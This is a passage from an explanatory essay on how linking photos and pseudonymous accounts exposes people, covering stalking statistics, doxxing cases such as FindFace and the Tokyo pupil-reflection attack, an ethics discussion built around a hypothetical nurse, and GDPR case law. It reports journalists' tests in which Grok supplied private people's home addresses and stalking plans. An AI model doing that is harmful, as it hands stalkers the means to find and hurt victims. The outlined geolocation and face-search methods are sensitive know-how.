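The researchers also measured how much the changes affected descriptions of the picture. They compared the wording of descriptions written before and after protection, on a scale from 0 (nothing shared) to 1. GPT-4o's descriptions scored 0.29, compared with 0.31 for weaker methods that left locations easier to find. For LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, the score was 0.41, compared with up to 0.62 for the weaker methods. The researchers give no score for two descriptions of the same unaltered picture, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference the changes caused.

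Stronger perturbations can make a picture less useful. Luo and colleagues allowed changes of up to 16 steps in a test on five pictures. None of the three models could then place any of the pictures within 564 meters of where it was taken, but o3 and Gemini also failed simple tasks such as reading a road sign or counting flowerpots. Two later proposals take other approaches. *GeoCloak* (2026) edits peripheral clues, and *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) uses a diffusion model, the type of AI behind many image generators.

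Hiding a photo's location doesn't necessarily stop someone from linking two accounts. GeoShield is designed to leave the rest of the scene recognizable, so a person could still notice the same patterned curtains in pictures from both.

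## How links are used to stalk, harass and expose people

Most stalking victims know their stalker, so the stalker usually knows their name. A rule that stops an assistant from naming strangers does little to protect these victims.

A 2019 survey by the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, published in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Office on Violence Against Women's Grant Funds Used to Address Stalking* (2022), counted about 3.4 million stalking victims in a year, 67% of whom knew the person responsible. The survey defined stalking as repeated unwanted contact or behavior that caused fear or serious distress, or would have done so in a reasonable person.

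| Stalker | All victims | In person only | Through technology only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former partner | 24.8% | 11.2% | 17.6% | 35.5% |
| Relative | 4.8% | 6.2% | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| Friend, neighbor, colleague or other acquaintance | 37.6% | 38.4% | 32.1% | 41.1% |
| Stranger | 18.1% | 30.1% | 19.3% | 12.2% |
| Victim couldn't say | 13.9% | 12.8% | 26.0% | 6.0% |

Some of the stalkers in the last row were probably people the victim knew, so the true share of known stalkers is likely above 67%. The reported share was highest, at 81%, among people stalked both in person and through technology. That group was also the most frightened, and 67% of them feared death or physical harm.

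Other surveys had similar results. *The National Intimate Partner and Sexual Violence Survey* found, using data from 2016 and 2017, that 19% of American women who had ever been stalked were stalked by a stranger. In England and Wales, the UK's statistics office estimated that 21% of stalking victims in the year to March 2024 were stalked by a partner or former partner and 9% by a relative (ONS, 2024). The rest include people stalked by friends, colleagues and neighbors as well as by strangers.

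Technology was involved in 80% of the American cases, but that figure includes ordinary phone calls and text messages. About a quarter of all victims said the stalker had monitored them through social media. The ONS figure for online methods was 42%.

### What a known stalker is missing

Many victims try to cut off contact. In the American survey, 63% blocked calls or messages, 27% changed personal information and 24% changed their daily activities. A former partner may then still know the victim's name, birthday and favorite films, but not her new account, her new town or the people she now spends time with.

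Among victims of in-person stalking, 42% said the stalker had harassed their friends or family for information or repeatedly asked them for it. A link between an old account and a new one could reveal the same information without friends or family having to disclose it. Some stalkers also have years to keep looking, since 24% of victims said the stalking had lasted two years or more.

A former partner is also better placed to link a woman to a new account than the researchers who tested account matching. He may have dozens of photographs of her face and years of private messages to compare with the account's writing. He knows which of her habits are unusual. If she has just blocked him, he has good reason to think a new account exists, which makes a match more likely to be correct.

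### From a known person to a hidden account

James Florence, an IT professional in Massachusetts, spent 16 years harassing women he knew. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (2025), he admitted breaking into victims' online accounts. He took over one woman's Facebook account in about 2012 and was still using it in November 2022. He also set up alerts on a data-aggregating website to notify him when the biographical details of at least two victims changed.

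Such an alert could reveal a new job or town. The stalker would not have to match any writing or faces, because the website has already attached the new details to the old profile. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* (2025), Florence also used the hacked accounts to watch his victims and collect more of their private material.

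This case shows how badly a stalker may want updates about people he already knows, but Florence broke into accounts and monitored records, so it isn't a clear example of someone finding a secret account. The Hacker News commenter who connected a dormant account to three active ones came closer to doing that, but nobody has reported that he stalked the person, and nobody confirmed the links. The main reasons to take this route seriously are therefore victims' reports of stalkers' persistence and the accuracy of account matching in tests.

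### From an intimate image to an everyday profile

The second route is much better documented. FindFace, a Russian service released in February 2016, let people upload a photograph and find similar faces on VKontakte, Russia's equivalent of Facebook. Its developers presented it as a way to make friends. Global Voices' *Facial Recognition Service Becomes a Weapon Against Russian Porn Actresses* (2016) reports that FindFace became popular after a software engineer used it to find two women he had photographed in St. Petersburg six years earlier. They had asked him to take their picture, but he had no way to send it to them.

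On April 9, users of Dvach, a Russian image board, began using the same service to find the VKontakte profiles of women who had appeared in pornography. They also targeted women listed on an escort site and repeatedly messaged the women's families to expose them, according to IBTimes UK.

Once the harassers had linked a still from a film to a woman's social media profile, they could use the profile to find people who knew her, even without working out her legal name. They also published archived copies of the profiles, so a woman who then deleted her account or made it private couldn't take back what they had already saved.

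VKontakte banned the harassers' group after a complaint from an anti-sexism community. According to Global Voices, FindFace's founder said he could not prevent people from using the service this way, although he offered to help identify those responsible. The engineer had made the same kind of request as the harassers, uploading a picture of a woman and asking for her profile.

The harassment continued after that campaign. AlgorithmWatch's *War Crimes OSINT, Harassment, Doxxing Police and Protesters* quotes a December 2019 warning from an online forum for escorts. Its writer described people taking a screenshot of a woman's face, finding her VKontakte profile through a new face search service, and sending the pictures to her friends and relatives. In 2020, Dvach users doxxed actresses from another pornographic film, publishing their private details without consent.

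Several outlets reported on the 2016 campaign, and VKontakte and FindFace's founder both responded to it, so it clearly happened. These sources don't show how many of the matches were correct. If FindFace returned a lookalike, the lookalike's family could have received the same messages.

### From harmless pictures to a home

In September 2019, a man attacked a young pop singer in Tokyo after following her home. He had used selfies she posted online to identify the railway station near her home. According to the South China Morning Post's *Japanese sex pest jailed for stalking pop idol*, he enlarged the pictures until he could see the scenery reflected in her eyes, then compared it with Google Street View.

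He identified the station from the reflections but did not learn her address from them. RNZ's *Selfie warning* (2019) says that he waited there until he saw her and then followed her. Distance errors in geolocation tests can therefore make a system look less dangerous than it is. A guess that is several hundred meters off may not identify an address, but it can be enough for someone who knows the target's face and is willing to wait outside a station.

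He was a fan who already knew who she was, and he could work out where she lived without selfies that showed her front door or a street sign. He did not use a chatbot. In Luo and colleagues' tests, AI models rarely worked out a location from the pictures with reflections.

The Tokyo District Court convicted him, so the attack is well established. His method is less certain, because the account of it comes from what he told police, as Japanese media reported it. WPTV's *Stalker suspect in Japan uses victim's pupil reflection to track her down* reports that Tokyo police declined to discuss the specifics at the time.

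### What chatbots have contributed so far

Several recent criminal cases involve both stalking and AI, but the AI usually did something other than find the victim.

Florence used details he already had about one woman to create at least three chatbots that impersonated her. If someone asked where she lived, a chatbot could give her real address and invite them over. The chatbots helped him expose her to strangers and could keep answering them when he was offline. He had supplied the address himself, so the chatbots weren't the source of any new information about her.

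Brett Dadig, a Pennsylvania podcaster, harassed women online and at gyms. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the 'Haters,' Indictment Says* reports that he called ChatGPT his "therapist" and "best friend", and that some of the women missed work or moved home because of him. The claim that ChatGPT encouraged him is his own (Ward, *Indictment says accused cyberstalker blames ChatGPT for condoning behavior*). He pleaded guilty to 11 counts in March 2026 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking*, 2026) and was sentenced to prison in October (WPXI, *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online*, 2026). ChatGPT may have made him bolder, but he didn't need it to find women he had seen at the gym.

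In another case, OpenAI reported a 25-year-old Florida man to the FBI after he told ChatGPT in detail how he planned to rape and kill his former girlfriend. He had started by discussing the breakup, her interests and the places she often went, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese report based on USA Today's coverage. He knew these things from dating her for six months. He also kept contacting her from phone numbers he generated with various apps.

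The police file in that case contained his messages but none of ChatGPT's replies, so it is strong evidence of his intent but doesn't show what help, if any, he received. He pleaded guilty in August 2026, as *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (Colton, 2026) also reported, and received eight years' probation.

Other offenders have used AI to make sexual images. *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that James Strahler received 15 years in prison for crimes that included threats and both real and AI-generated sexual images. The U.S. Department of Justice also announced a guilty plea by Joshua Stilman, who used AI-generated pornography to cyberstalk someone. Image generators can give a stalker a new way to humiliate a victim whose accounts he has already found.

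Journalists' tests provide the most direct evidence that a chatbot will help find someone. In December 2025, Futurism gave xAI's chatbot Grok the names of 33 people who weren't public figures and asked for their addresses. Ten answers contained a correct, current home address. Dupré, writing for the same site, found that Grok also gave detailed plans when asked about stalking.

A test like this shows what a stalker could have obtained, but not that any stalker did. The test also started with names, so it measured how readily Grok would look up a known person rather than whether Grok could link unnamed records. In *Dear Chatbots*, Sherman (2026) connects the results to data brokers, which collect and sell personal information. If the address is already in a broker's listing, the chatbot mainly makes it quicker to find.

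Wilkins reported in *Grok Appears to Have Doxxed Dave Portnoy's Home Address* that Grok also appeared to give a celebrity's home address after the celebrity posted a picture of his front lawn. That is closer to the Japanese case, but a celebrity's address may be available elsewhere, so Grok may not have worked it out from the picture.

None of these criminal cases provides evidence that a chatbot linked a victim's accounts or photographs. That is weak reassurance, because only 29% of victims in the American survey reported the stalking to police, and a victim who learns that a stalker has found her new account may never learn how. Investigators can also obtain months of a suspect's chats without seeing the chatbot's answers, as the Florida file shows.

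### When the link is wrong

A false link can target anyone, including people with no connection to the original dispute. After a white supremacist rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, in August 2017, people online tried to identify the marchers from photographs. One bearded man wore an "Arkansas Engineering" T-shirt, and the searchers decided that he was a bearded engineering professor at the University of Arkansas. The professor had been more than a thousand miles away, at an art museum in Arkansas with his wife and a colleague.

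The New York Times reported that strangers accused him of racism, demanded that the university fire him and posted his home address. He and his wife spent the weekend at a colleague's home because they feared for their safety. The T-shirt had narrowed the search only to the thousands of students, staff and graduates of one engineering school, yet the searchers treated a resemblance within that group as proof.

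A location can mislead people in the same way. In June 2020, police in Maryland asked for help identifying a cyclist filmed attacking young people who were putting up posters on a trail. Online searchers found a man whose exercise app showed a ride on that trail on the date the police had given. The police had the date wrong, and his ride was on a different day from the attack. They soon corrected the mistake, but many people who saw the accusation never saw the correction. New York magazine reported that the man received many threats and that strangers published his address.

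Harassers can also create false links on purpose. Florence made 62 accounts, many made to look as though the women ran them. He used their names and photographs, and sometimes tagged their real accounts. Men who believed the fake profiles contacted the women. One victim said she was nervous even in the grocery store, in case someone there thought they had talked to her online.

An assistant could compare pictures from one of those fake profiles with a woman's real photographs and correctly conclude that both show the same person. The user might then assume she wrote the posts, although she had no control over the account. Twitter refused to remove one of the fake accounts, which was still public in February 2025.

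## Whether a link harms someone who is never named

In those cases, somebody went on to contact, threaten or accuse the person whose images or accounts had been linked. That doesn't always happen. Suppose a nurse has two pseudonymous accounts. She uses one to give professional advice, mostly to students and newly qualified nurses, and the other to write about recovering from an addiction to painkillers. A stranger compares the accounts and proves that the same person writes both, but never learns her name. Has the stranger harmed her?

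One view is that linking an unnamed person's accounts is at most a step toward harm, which begins only when someone names or contacts her. Another is that the link itself wrongs her, whatever happens next. A third is that whoever makes the link imposes a risk on her, because if she accidentally reveals who she is on either account, everything on both could now be traced to her.

People who give these answers are sometimes answering different questions, because harming someone is different from wronging them. Harming the nurse means leaving her worse off, while wronging her means treating her in a way she has a right to object to. Someone who secretly reads her diary and puts it back has wronged her, but may have left her no worse off. The law professor Ryan Calo makes a similar distinction in *The Boundaries of Privacy Harm* (2011), arguing that privacy harms and privacy violations can each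 occur without the other.

### Harm begins with naming or contact

Most of what the nurse fears, such as being disciplined by her employer or confronted by a relative, can happen only if they find out who she is. If the stranger closes both pages and forgets about them, her job, friendships and recovery go on as before.

Even critics of this view accept part of it. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, accept that records without names may make it harder to turn up at someone's door with a folder of damaging facts. Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, a legal scholar who wants data protection law to cover nameless profiles, accepts in *Singling out people without knowing their names* (2016) that a leak of such profiles is less likely to embarrass anyone. People who see the file learn that somebody with a certain browser identifier visited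 an embarrassing website, but they don't immediately see who it was. He also says in *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2015) that merging databases is harder without names.

A rule that treats a link as harmful only when the person is named or contacted is also easy to apply. Readers can notice connections between accounts without meaning any harm, and a forum moderator has to look for them when someone evades a ban. In *Distinguishing Privacy Law*, Angel and Calo (2024) worry that if too many problems are described as privacy problems, a skeptical court may discount a serious harm and lose sight of the value at stake. If a hospital refused to hire the nurse because she was in recovery, she might do better to complain of discrimination than of a privacy violation.

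But the stranger can message either account without knowing her name, or reply to her advice with a remark about her last relapse. Her students would see the remark, and she could lose a reputation she spent years building solely under a handle. *What's in a Name?* (Marx, 1999) lists seven types of identity knowledge, and a legal name is only one of them. Others include location and distinctive patterns of appearance or behavior.

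Companies can also treat people differently without knowing their names. In *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent*, Barocas and Nissenbaum quote an industry boast that "the beauty of what we do is we don't know who you are". A website that linked the nurse's accounts could show her advertisements for rehabilitation clinics or stop showing her advertisements for hospital jobs, and she might never learn why.

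Defenders of the view can reasonably widen "contact" to include any use of the link that affects her. But they then give up the idea that the name matters in itself, and claim only that a link does no harm until someone uses it.

### The link as a wrong in itself

The philosopher Kathleen Wallace (1999), in *Anonymity*, defines anonymity as "noncoordinatability of traits in a given respect". A trait can be anything true of a person, such as a job, an illness or a way of writing. Observers coordinate two traits when they can tell that both belong to one person. Readers of the advice account know that its author is a nurse who gives good advice on wound dressings. Some of them may also have read the recovery posts, but they can't tell that the nurse wrote them.

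The words "in a given respect" mean that anonymity can be partial. The nurse may have told a friend about the advice account and still be anonymous to that friend as the author of the recovery posts. By Wallace's definition, the stranger has ended her anonymity in the respect she cared about most without naming her.

The novelist William Thackeray told a story that works the same way. A priest tells his fellow dinner guests that the first person whose confession he heard was a murderer. A marquis then arrives and introduces himself as the priest's first penitent. Neither remark identifies the murderer on its own, but anyone who heard both knows it is the marquis.

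Wallace's definition describes what the nurse has lost, but it doesn't show that she was entitled to keep it. Suppose a man uses a second account to praise his own product, and a customer links it to his first. He loses anonymity in the same way the nurse does, but few people would say that the customer wronged him. So the nurse's separation of her accounts must deserve respect for some further reason.

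Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher who studies information technology, argues in *The Meaning of Anonymity in an Information Age* (1999) that withholding a name no longer protects people, because a combination of other details can lead to them just as well. To stay anonymous, they have to withhold whatever information would let others reach them. She and Barocas later describe what is at stake in anonymity as reachability, "the possibility of knocking on your door, hauling you out of bed" or threatening you with sanctions.

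A link between accounts can matter even if it names no one, because the person can still be reached, but not every such link wrongs her. The stranger could already message both accounts. The link lets him raise her addiction through her professional account and gives him more clues to where she works. If it did neither, she would have no complaint on this ground.

*Beyond the Concept of Anonymity* (Lundgren, 2020) raises the objection that reachability is too narrow, because people who have lost their anonymity may suffer from the effort of staying out of reach. The nurse might leave the recovery forum, and lose its support, to avoid a confrontation that would never have happened.

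Nissenbaum's better-known theory is contextual integrity, the idea behind Yang and colleagues' test of location disclosure. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* describes it as a dominant, perhaps the dominant, theory of privacy among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) holds that each setting has norms about what information is appropriate there and how it may spread. Barocas and Nissenbaum compare a new flow of information with those norms by looking at who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and under what conditions it is shared.

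On the recovery forum, the nurse writes about her cravings and relapses for readers who are mostly in recovery too, on the understanding that they will connect what she writes only with her handle there. The link breaks that condition and reveals her posts to someone who knows her as a professional. If he tells her students, they will know too.

*Protecting Privacy in an Information Age* (Nissenbaum, 1998) quotes a similar example from the philosopher Ferdinand Schoeman. A woman is active in the gay pride movement in San Francisco but keeps her sexuality private from her family and coworkers in Sacramento, about 90 miles away. The nurse maintains a similar separation by using two handles. Schoeman asks whether appearing on San Francisco's public streets means the woman has given up any right to feel violated if someone confronts her elsewhere.

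However, norms might be only habits, and if people got used to account matching, perhaps nobody would object to it. Nissenbaum accepts that a norm carries moral weight only if it protects something of value. She draws on the philosopher James Rachels, who argued that people shape their relationships partly by choosing what to tell whom. The nurse can be a teacher to one group and a fellow patient to another because each group knows different things about her.

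The norms also vary between settings. On a forum that bans duplicate accounts, a moderator who links two accounts to the same person breaks no norm. Linking accounts can therefore be acceptable under contextual integrity even though what the stranger did was wrong, and anyone applying the theory has to know how the particular forum works.

In *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, the law professor Daniel Solove (2006) treats aggregation as a problem of its own, because joining pieces of information can reveal facts that the person never expected anyone to learn from the separate pieces. Suppose the nurse mentions on her advice account that she works on a surgical ward. Although she wrote this on neither account, together they suggest that someone recovering from an addiction to painkillers handles painkillers at work. A reader might then suspect her of stealing them, with no more evidence than there was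 for thinking the AOL widow was ill.

Solove separates aggregation from identification, which connects information to a particular flesh-and-blood person. "High aggregation and low identification" fairly describes what the stranger has. But a link isn't necessarily wrong because it is aggregation, since an online shop also aggregates purchases to recommend a book. Angel and Calo complain that Solove's taxonomy offers no useful test of what counts as a privacy problem.

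In *Against Privacy Essentialism*, Solove (2026) replies that the things people call privacy resemble each other without sharing any single feature, and that courts and companies that define privacy narrowly overlook real harms. This is a good reason not to dismiss the nurse's complaint just because nobody has her name. Whether the complaint succeeds still depends on the stranger's reasons and how much the link harms her.

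Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that advertising companies follow individuals with identifiers such as cookies, small files that let a website recognize a browser. A name would often be less useful to them, because several people can share one. He points out that some companies have labeled individual browsers "disabled/handicapped", and that a company can use such labels to discriminate. He concludes that singling someone out is enough to call for protection, whether or not anyone can name them.

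That argument applies well to a website that joins the nurse's accounts to target her, but less well to a stranger who does nothing with what he knows. Several of Zuiderveen Borgesius's other concerns, such as leaks and unexpected later uses, are about what might happen after a link is made, so they support calling the link a risk as much as calling it a wrong.

### Posts that anyone could read

The stranger could say in his defense that the nurse published every word he read. Nissenbaum calls this argument "knock-down" because so many philosophers, judges and businesses have found it decisive. If you walk through town in a red sweater, you can't expect other people to look away, forget what you were wearing or keep quiet about it, because requiring that would restrict their freedom too much.

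The philosopher William Parent defined the right to privacy as covering only personal facts that no public source has documented. By that definition, the nurse had no privacy left to lose. Nissenbaum replies that a theory so far from ordinary judgment isn't much use. About 30,000 people wrote to protest a company's plan to sell a database of American households, although its executives said the database contained only public, non-sensitive information. Nissenbaum accepts that indignation alone doesn't prove a moral violation, but thinks it calls for an explanation.

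An American court once applied the knock-down argument to a case much like linkage. In *United States v. Scott* (1992), tax agents had collected a man's shredded documents from his garbage and reassembled the 5/32-inch strips. The court called shredding a failed attempt at privacy and allowed the agents to apply "human ingenuity" to what he had thrown away. By the same reasoning, the nurse's separate handles could look like a failed attempt at privacy.

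Nissenbaum's main answer is that the argument is imprecise about what people have agreed to expose. Shoppers accept that others in the store can see into their carts, but they haven't agreed to let anyone record the contents, combine them with other records and sell the result. In the same way, the nurse published two sets of posts without disclosing that one person wrote both, which is what the stranger set out to learn.

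The chance that someone will notice it depends on how much work that takes, even if he could say that any observer might have noticed it. Nissenbaum quotes a detective novel in which a murder suspect says that hundreds of people saw him jogging in Central Park, but admits that this doesn't quite give him an alibi, since none of them had any reason to remember him.

Practical obscurity is the protection people get when information about them is public but hard to find or put together. The US Supreme Court relied on this idea in 1989 when it held that releasing a person's FBI rap sheet, a compiled criminal record, would invade their privacy. The arrests and convictions on a rap sheet may all appear in public records. *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, a summary of Solove's article by the digital rights organization Open Rights Group, quotes the court's contrast between what a diligent search of courthouses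 and police stations might turn up and "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information".

A skeptic could argue that this obscurity was only a side effect of poor tools, and that nobody has a right to benefit from other people's inefficiency. That is fair when someone posted everything under one handle and hoped nobody would scroll back far enough. It is a weaker argument against the nurse, because she took trouble to keep her accounts separate, and anyone who discovers the link can see that she did. The man who shredded his papers also took trouble, and he lost in court. But the court was deciding what investigators could do with his garbage, and its ruling doesn't mean his neighbors would have been right to piece together his letters out of curiosity.

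The argument about freedom does show that merely noticing a link isn't wrong. A student who follows both accounts might recognize a turn of phrase without trying, and can't choose to forget it. The nurse can more reasonably ask people not to look for links, record them or tell others about them. Everyone would still be free to read whatever she posts.

### A link that nobody uses

Suppose the stranger never tells anyone and the nurse never finds out. Calo recognizes two kinds of privacy harm: the distress of believing somebody is watching, and the use of information against the person it concerns. The nurse has suffered neither. Someone who believes the link wrongs her can accept this, because a wrong doesn't need to cause further damage, but explaining how the link could have harmed her is harder.

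One explanation is that people behave differently when they expect others to keep records. Larry Hunter, another writer Nissenbaum quotes, imagines neighbors who write down everything they see from their windows and then combine their notes into profiles of everyone who passes. He argues that the record would change how people act in public even if nobody ever used it. But this can happen only if people know or suspect that the record exists, so a link the nurse never hears about can't make her more cautious.

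The general practice of linking can still discourage other people from writing. A second nurse, newly in recovery, might read that software can match accounts by what their owners write about, and decide not to join the forum. Nobody has linked her to anything, and there is no record of what she would have written, but she and the forum's members lose the help they might have given each other.

GPPi's *Rethinking Anonymity for the Information Age* (2017) quotes Nissenbaum's view that anonymity matters because it gives people a safe way to act and participate. If she is right, the stranger's link leaves the first nurse no worse off but still contributes to a harmful practice if it becomes known, because known links discourage other people from participating. A link that stays secret forever doesn't have this effect.

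The size of this effect is hard to measure, because people who keep quiet leave little evidence. Zuiderveen Borgesius cites Marthews and Tucker's 2014 study of Google searches, which suggested that people searched less for terms they thought might get them in trouble with the US government. The study supports the idea that people hold back when they expect to be monitored. But a government can punish people in ways a stranger can't, and searching isn't the same as posting on a forum, so the study can't show how many people avoid support forums for fear of account matching.

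### The link as a risk

Before the stranger linked the two accounts, someone could attach her name to the recovery posts only if she let slip an identifying detail on the recovery account, such as a photograph of her front door. Now anyone who knows about the link can also do so if she lets one slip on the advice account.

Suppose that in any year there is a 1% chance that the recovery account reveals her name, and a 10% chance that the advice account does, because she mentions conferences and colleagues there. These figures are invented. If slips on the two accounts are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is:

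1 − (1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.10) = 0.109

The yearly chance that someone who knows the link can name the person who wrote the recovery posts has therefore risen from 1% to about 11%. Over ten years at the same rates, the chance would be about 68% with the link and 10% without it. Joining more accounts raises the risk further. If five accounts each have a 5% chance of a slip in a year, the chance of at least one slip that year is about 23%.

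The nurse doesn't know this has happened, so she has no reason to delete her posts about conferences. Opening a new recovery account might not help either. As Narayanan and Shmatikov warned after the Netflix attack, someone who holds an old record can use it to recognize a new handle. Solove calls this kind of problem insecurity, a category that covers leaving people's information exposed to misuse that hasn't happened yet.

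Most people would object to a drunk driver who got home without hitting anyone, because he put other people's lives at risk even though he may seem to have harmed nobody. Everyday life also involves imposing small risks on others, so anyone who objects to a link because of its risk has to say which risks are acceptable. That depends on the size of the risk, and on whether the person agreed to it or gets anything in return. A friend who knows about both accounts is a risk to the nurse too, but she chose to trust that friend. She didn't choose to trust the stranger, and she gains nothing from what he did.

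The stranger might also say that he has added almost nothing to her risk, because if anyone could make the same link in a few minutes, her recovery posts were already nearly as exposed. He is right about his own contribution, but as matching gets easier, each person who does it adds less to her risk while her total risk keeps growing. A service that links accounts for anyone who asks can't use the same excuse, because it helps make matching easy.

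The main weakness of treating links as risks is that nobody knows how large the risks are. Accuracy tests measure how often links are correct, not how often a correct link later leads to a name, a threat or a visit. The cases of stalking and harassment show that this happens, but we can't calculate a rate from them.

### When the accounts belong to different people

Suppose the stranger was wrong, and somebody else writes the recovery posts. The nurse who gives advice has never been addicted to anything. By Wallace's definition she has lost no anonymity, because no single person has both traits. The stranger has revealed no secret about her. But her students could stop trusting her, and a hospital could investigate her, just as if the link were true.

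Linkage can do harm even when the link is wrong, so the harm doesn't come only from revealing the truth. Solove's taxonomy accounts for the harm to the wrongly linked person by including distortion, which means misleading other people about someone. Contextual integrity covers the harm to the person who really wrote the recovery posts, because readers she didn't choose are now discussing her relapses as evidence against a stranger.

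If harm begins when someone uses a link, a false link can do as much damage as a true one and may be even harder to deal with. To show that she didn't write the recovery posts, the nurse might have to say where she was on certain dates or publish details of her medical history. More convincing evidence is also more likely to reveal her name.

### Private, published and bulk links

The stranger could keep the true link to himself or post it on the advice forum without naming anyone. He could also run clustering software on every account on both forums. The views about links differ most over what he does in private.

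| | Harm begins with use | The link is a wrong | The link is a risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| True link kept private | No harm | A wrong if he went looking for it, but not if he merely noticed | A small risk, which grows if he keeps notes |
| True link published without a name | Harm once a reader acts on it | A more serious wrong, because it brings her recovery posts to the people she kept them from | A large risk, because any reader may be able to add the name |
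| Bulk clustering | No harm until someone uses the results | A wrong to members who kept accounts apart, unless the forums' norms allow it | Probably the largest total risk, because one leak could expose everyone |

The views differ less once the stranger publishes the link, because some of his readers may know the nurse's name even though he doesn't. If 20 colleagues know that she runs the advice account, all 20 will learn from his post that she is in recovery from addiction. He has in effect named her to them, and deleting the post later won't make them forget it. Even someone who thinks that harm begins only with naming or contact therefore has good reason to condemn what he did.

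Bulk clustering joins accounts that nobody was curious about. Suppose the software produces a file of 1,000 links and 90% are correct. The other 100 would join pairs of strangers by mistake. Some of the correct links might connect a serious account to one for jokes, while others might be like the nurse's. The person who made the file can't tell how many are sensitive without looking at them.

The risk depends largely on what happens to the file afterward. If the stranger only wants to know how many members have two accounts, he can count the groups and delete the links, which removes most of the risk. If he keeps the file, somebody may steal it, or the police may ask for it. Zuiderveen Borgesius cites both leaks and police requests as reasons why storing information about millions of people is inherently risky.

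On any of these views, the stranger shouldn't publish the nurse's link, taunt her with it or give it to a hospital that might employ her. They all allow the nurse to check whether her own two accounts are easy to match, and a reader to connect accounts whose owner openly mentions both. They differ on true links that stay private and files that nobody opens. The stranger may be sure that he will never use what he finds, but anyone he asks to make the link has to rely on his word.

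## What law and company rules say about unnamed people

The stranger linked the nurse's two accounts without ever learning her name. European privacy law can cover a link between nameless records, although it exempts some private individuals. A leading American ruling on face scans, by contrast, requires that a scan be able to identify someone. AI companies' rules are clearest about naming people and about harmful purposes, and much less clear about a user who only wants to know whether two records match.

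### Personal data without a name

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which it defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Besides names, the identifiers it lists include identification numbers, location data, online identifiers and features specific to someone's body or social life. The nurse's handle is an online identifier, so posts under it can be personal data even if no reader knows who she is.

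Under the GDPR, whether an unnamed person is identifiable depends on the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, time and available technology. The regulation's introductory text gives singling out as an example of such a means. Lawyers disagree about whether singling a person out is enough to make them identifiable or has to lead toward a civil identity.

In *Breyer* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice considered whether IP addresses, the numbers that devices use on the internet, were personal data when German government websites recorded them. The government couldn't name visitors from these numbers, but internet providers could, and the law offered ways to get their help, for example after a cyberattack. The Court held that this could make the addresses personal data for the government, but not if identifying the visitors were illegal or took disproportionate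 effort.

Because the test depends on cost and technology, its results can change while its wording stays the same. Lermen and colleagues' agents tried to identify Hacker News users from their comments, at a cost of a few dollars per account. This makes it harder to argue that nobody would spend hours working out who wrote a few hundred forum comments, at least when the writers reveal as much as those users did.

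The GDPR also defines "pseudonymization" as processing personal data so that nobody can attribute them to a particular person without additional information, which the organization must keep separately and protect. A hospital does this when it replaces patients' names with codes and locks away the list of codes. The nurse's choice of handles doesn't meet this definition, because nobody is guarding the information that connects them to her.

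An organization that links personal data needs a legal basis, such as the person's consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own interests and rights. A forum that links accounts to enforce a ban can reasonably claim a legitimate interest. A company that links the nurse's accounts to sell the result has a much weaker claim, because she wouldn't expect anyone to use her recovery posts that way.

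Some of the nurse's rights are hard to use without a name, though. The GDPR doesn't require an organization to find out who someone is just to comply with it. If the organization can show that it can't identify her, it may not have to give her a copy of her data or delete it, unless she supplies enough information to prove which records are hers. So she might have to confirm that the link is correct to have it deleted.

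### When data count as anonymous

Data that are truly anonymous fall outside the GDPR. In a 2014 opinion, the Article 29 Working Party, then the body of European privacy regulators, proposed three tests for whether a dataset is anonymous: singling out, linkability and inference. A dataset fails the linkability test if someone can link at least two records about the same person or group, in one database or two.

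A dataset that passes all three tests is anonymous by the regulators' standard. If it fails one, the organization has to study the risk of identification closely before calling it anonymous. A link between two nameless records therefore counts against anonymity, even if nobody can attach a name to either.

The Working Party also explained that pseudonymization is a security measure and doesn't make data anonymous. If an organization gives each person a code, as AOL did, that person's records are still linked to each other. Giving every record a fresh code would break those links, but people could still restore some of them by comparing the records' contents.

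The opinion is a limited guide for AI assistants. It isn't binding, and the regulators wrote it under the law that preceded the GDPR, for organizations that want to release or reuse a dataset. It doesn't settle whether someone with two screenshots may ask if the same person wrote both.

### EDPS v SRB

In September 2025 the Court of Justice decided a case about comments that had codes instead of names. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had taken charge of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017. It later invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they were owed compensation. It sent some of the comments, each marked with a code, to Deloitte, an accounting and consulting firm. Only the SRB could connect the codes to the writers.

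Several writers complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed that the SRB should have told them. A lower court annulled that decision in 2023, partly because the EDPS hadn't examined whether Deloitte could identify the writers. The Court of Justice then overturned that judgment.

The Court held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expresses it, so regulators don't need to examine its content, purpose and effect to establish that link. This helps people who write under a pseudonym. Posts on a recovery forum, for example, are just as closely tied to their author.

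The Court also held that coded data are not automatically personal data for everyone who holds them. The comments remained personal data for the SRB, which had the key. Whether they were personal data for Deloitte depended on whether it could reasonably identify the writers, including by checking the comments against other information. The SRB had to consider its duty to inform people separately, when it collected the comments and from its own point of view, so it couldn't rely on Deloitte being unable to identify the writers later.

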